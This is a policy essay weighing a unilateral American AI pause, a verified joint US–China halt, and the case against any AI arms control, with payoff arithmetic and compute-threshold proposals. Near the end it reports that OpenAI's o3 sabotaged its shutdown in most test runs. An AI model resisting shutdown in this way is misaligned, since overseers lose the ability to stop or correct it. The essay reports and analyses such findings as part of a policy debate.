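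Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. These last two figures follow their explanation, since the printed table swaps them. If *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. A pause would only have to raise Beijing's estimate of *p* from, say, 5% to 15%, without convincing it that Washington was sincere.

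Calls to slow AI development are unlikely to be convincing while companies keep releasing new models. She Zongming mocked the leading American companies for making such calls while taking turns to launch the world's best system. A pause would answer that criticism, and a short one would not erase the American lead, even if the lead is as small as Raschka estimates.

However, the 11% figure depends on how much Beijing values a joint halt. If mutual restraint is worth *R* points to China and the other payoffs stay the same, China should hold back only when *p*, the chance of American restraint, exceeds 1/(*R* − 1). At *R* = 3, the required chance rises to 50%. At *R* = 2, China would be indifferent even if it were certain of American restraint, and at lower values it would race despite that certainty. An American pause mainly raises *p*, while evidence about the danger of AI raises *R*. A pause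 can therefore succeed if the rival already fears AI, but it can fail completely without that fear.

China would also have to see that the pause was real. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states avoid arms control when monitoring strong enough to prove compliance would also expose their secrets. Admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres would raise this problem. Independent auditors might reduce it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think the basic disclosures they propose could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. No government has tried such a system with a rival.

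### The case for waiting until both sides can verify a halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to threaten human extinction. They oppose relying on one country's restraint because others would continue development. Even if the United States and China both halted, another developer would overtake them, probably within a couple of years, unless the two powers enforced the halt worldwide.

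Their draft agreement would work as follows:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones.
- Members restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring. They check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers.
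- The halt lasts until the danger has passed, which could take decades.

These limits are far tighter than the 10²⁶ threshold. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have stopped it. Research is limited as well because it reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Without the research rules, companies could then rebuild today's frontier models legally.

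A verified joint halt would preserve more security than a lone pause, because neither side would have to guess what the other was doing. But MIRI itself acknowledges that the political will for a joint halt does not exist. Supporters of a first step can reply that someone has to create that will. The main nuclear powers stopped testing one by one before they signed the test ban in 1996, and none of them waited for a treaty to enter into force. The draft also proposes to begin with confidence-building and transparency, which one country could start alone.

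MIRI makes a fair objection to comparing an AI pause with a nuclear test moratorium. During a moratorium, the nuclear powers could monitor each other's test sites with seismometers, and most of them had already learned what they needed from testing. AI companies have not finished their research, and a rival can't detect that research from another continent. Transparency is therefore a better candidate for a unilateral first step than a long halt, because whoever takes it loses little of their lead and it makes a later halt easier to check.

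### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg reject both a pause and an agreement. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to any limits while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone else while it sped up would help it catch up. In the terms used above, they expect *s* to be above 1.

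They also think inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They want Washington to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's control of these could last five to ten years.

The argument about verification is strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a limit on the largest training projects, which Katzke and Futerman think governments could distinguish from ordinary civilian use. Kaplan's disclosure makes these projects harder to distinguish, because they need fewer operations than many people had assumed, but it does not make chips impossible to track.

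Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying China restricted chips also depends on tracking them. They describe such chips reaching China through false paperwork in Singapore and through rented cloud services, and take this as proof that nobody could enforce an agreement, but the same leaks would undermine their policy. If better enforcement could keep chips from China for ten years, as they hope, some of the same methods could help check how many chips each side had under a joint limit. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

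The prediction that China would cheat may well be right, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a serious precedent. That precedent is a reason to require verification before a long halt rather than trust a signature. It is less relevant to a short American pause, which would require no Chinese promise and which Washington could end after a few weeks if nothing changed.

They are less convincing on the danger that makes people want a pause. They report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs without an instruction to allow it and in 7 of 100 with one. They conclude that finding some way to control the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". But export controls, which keep chips out of China, would not stop an American company from losing control of its own model.
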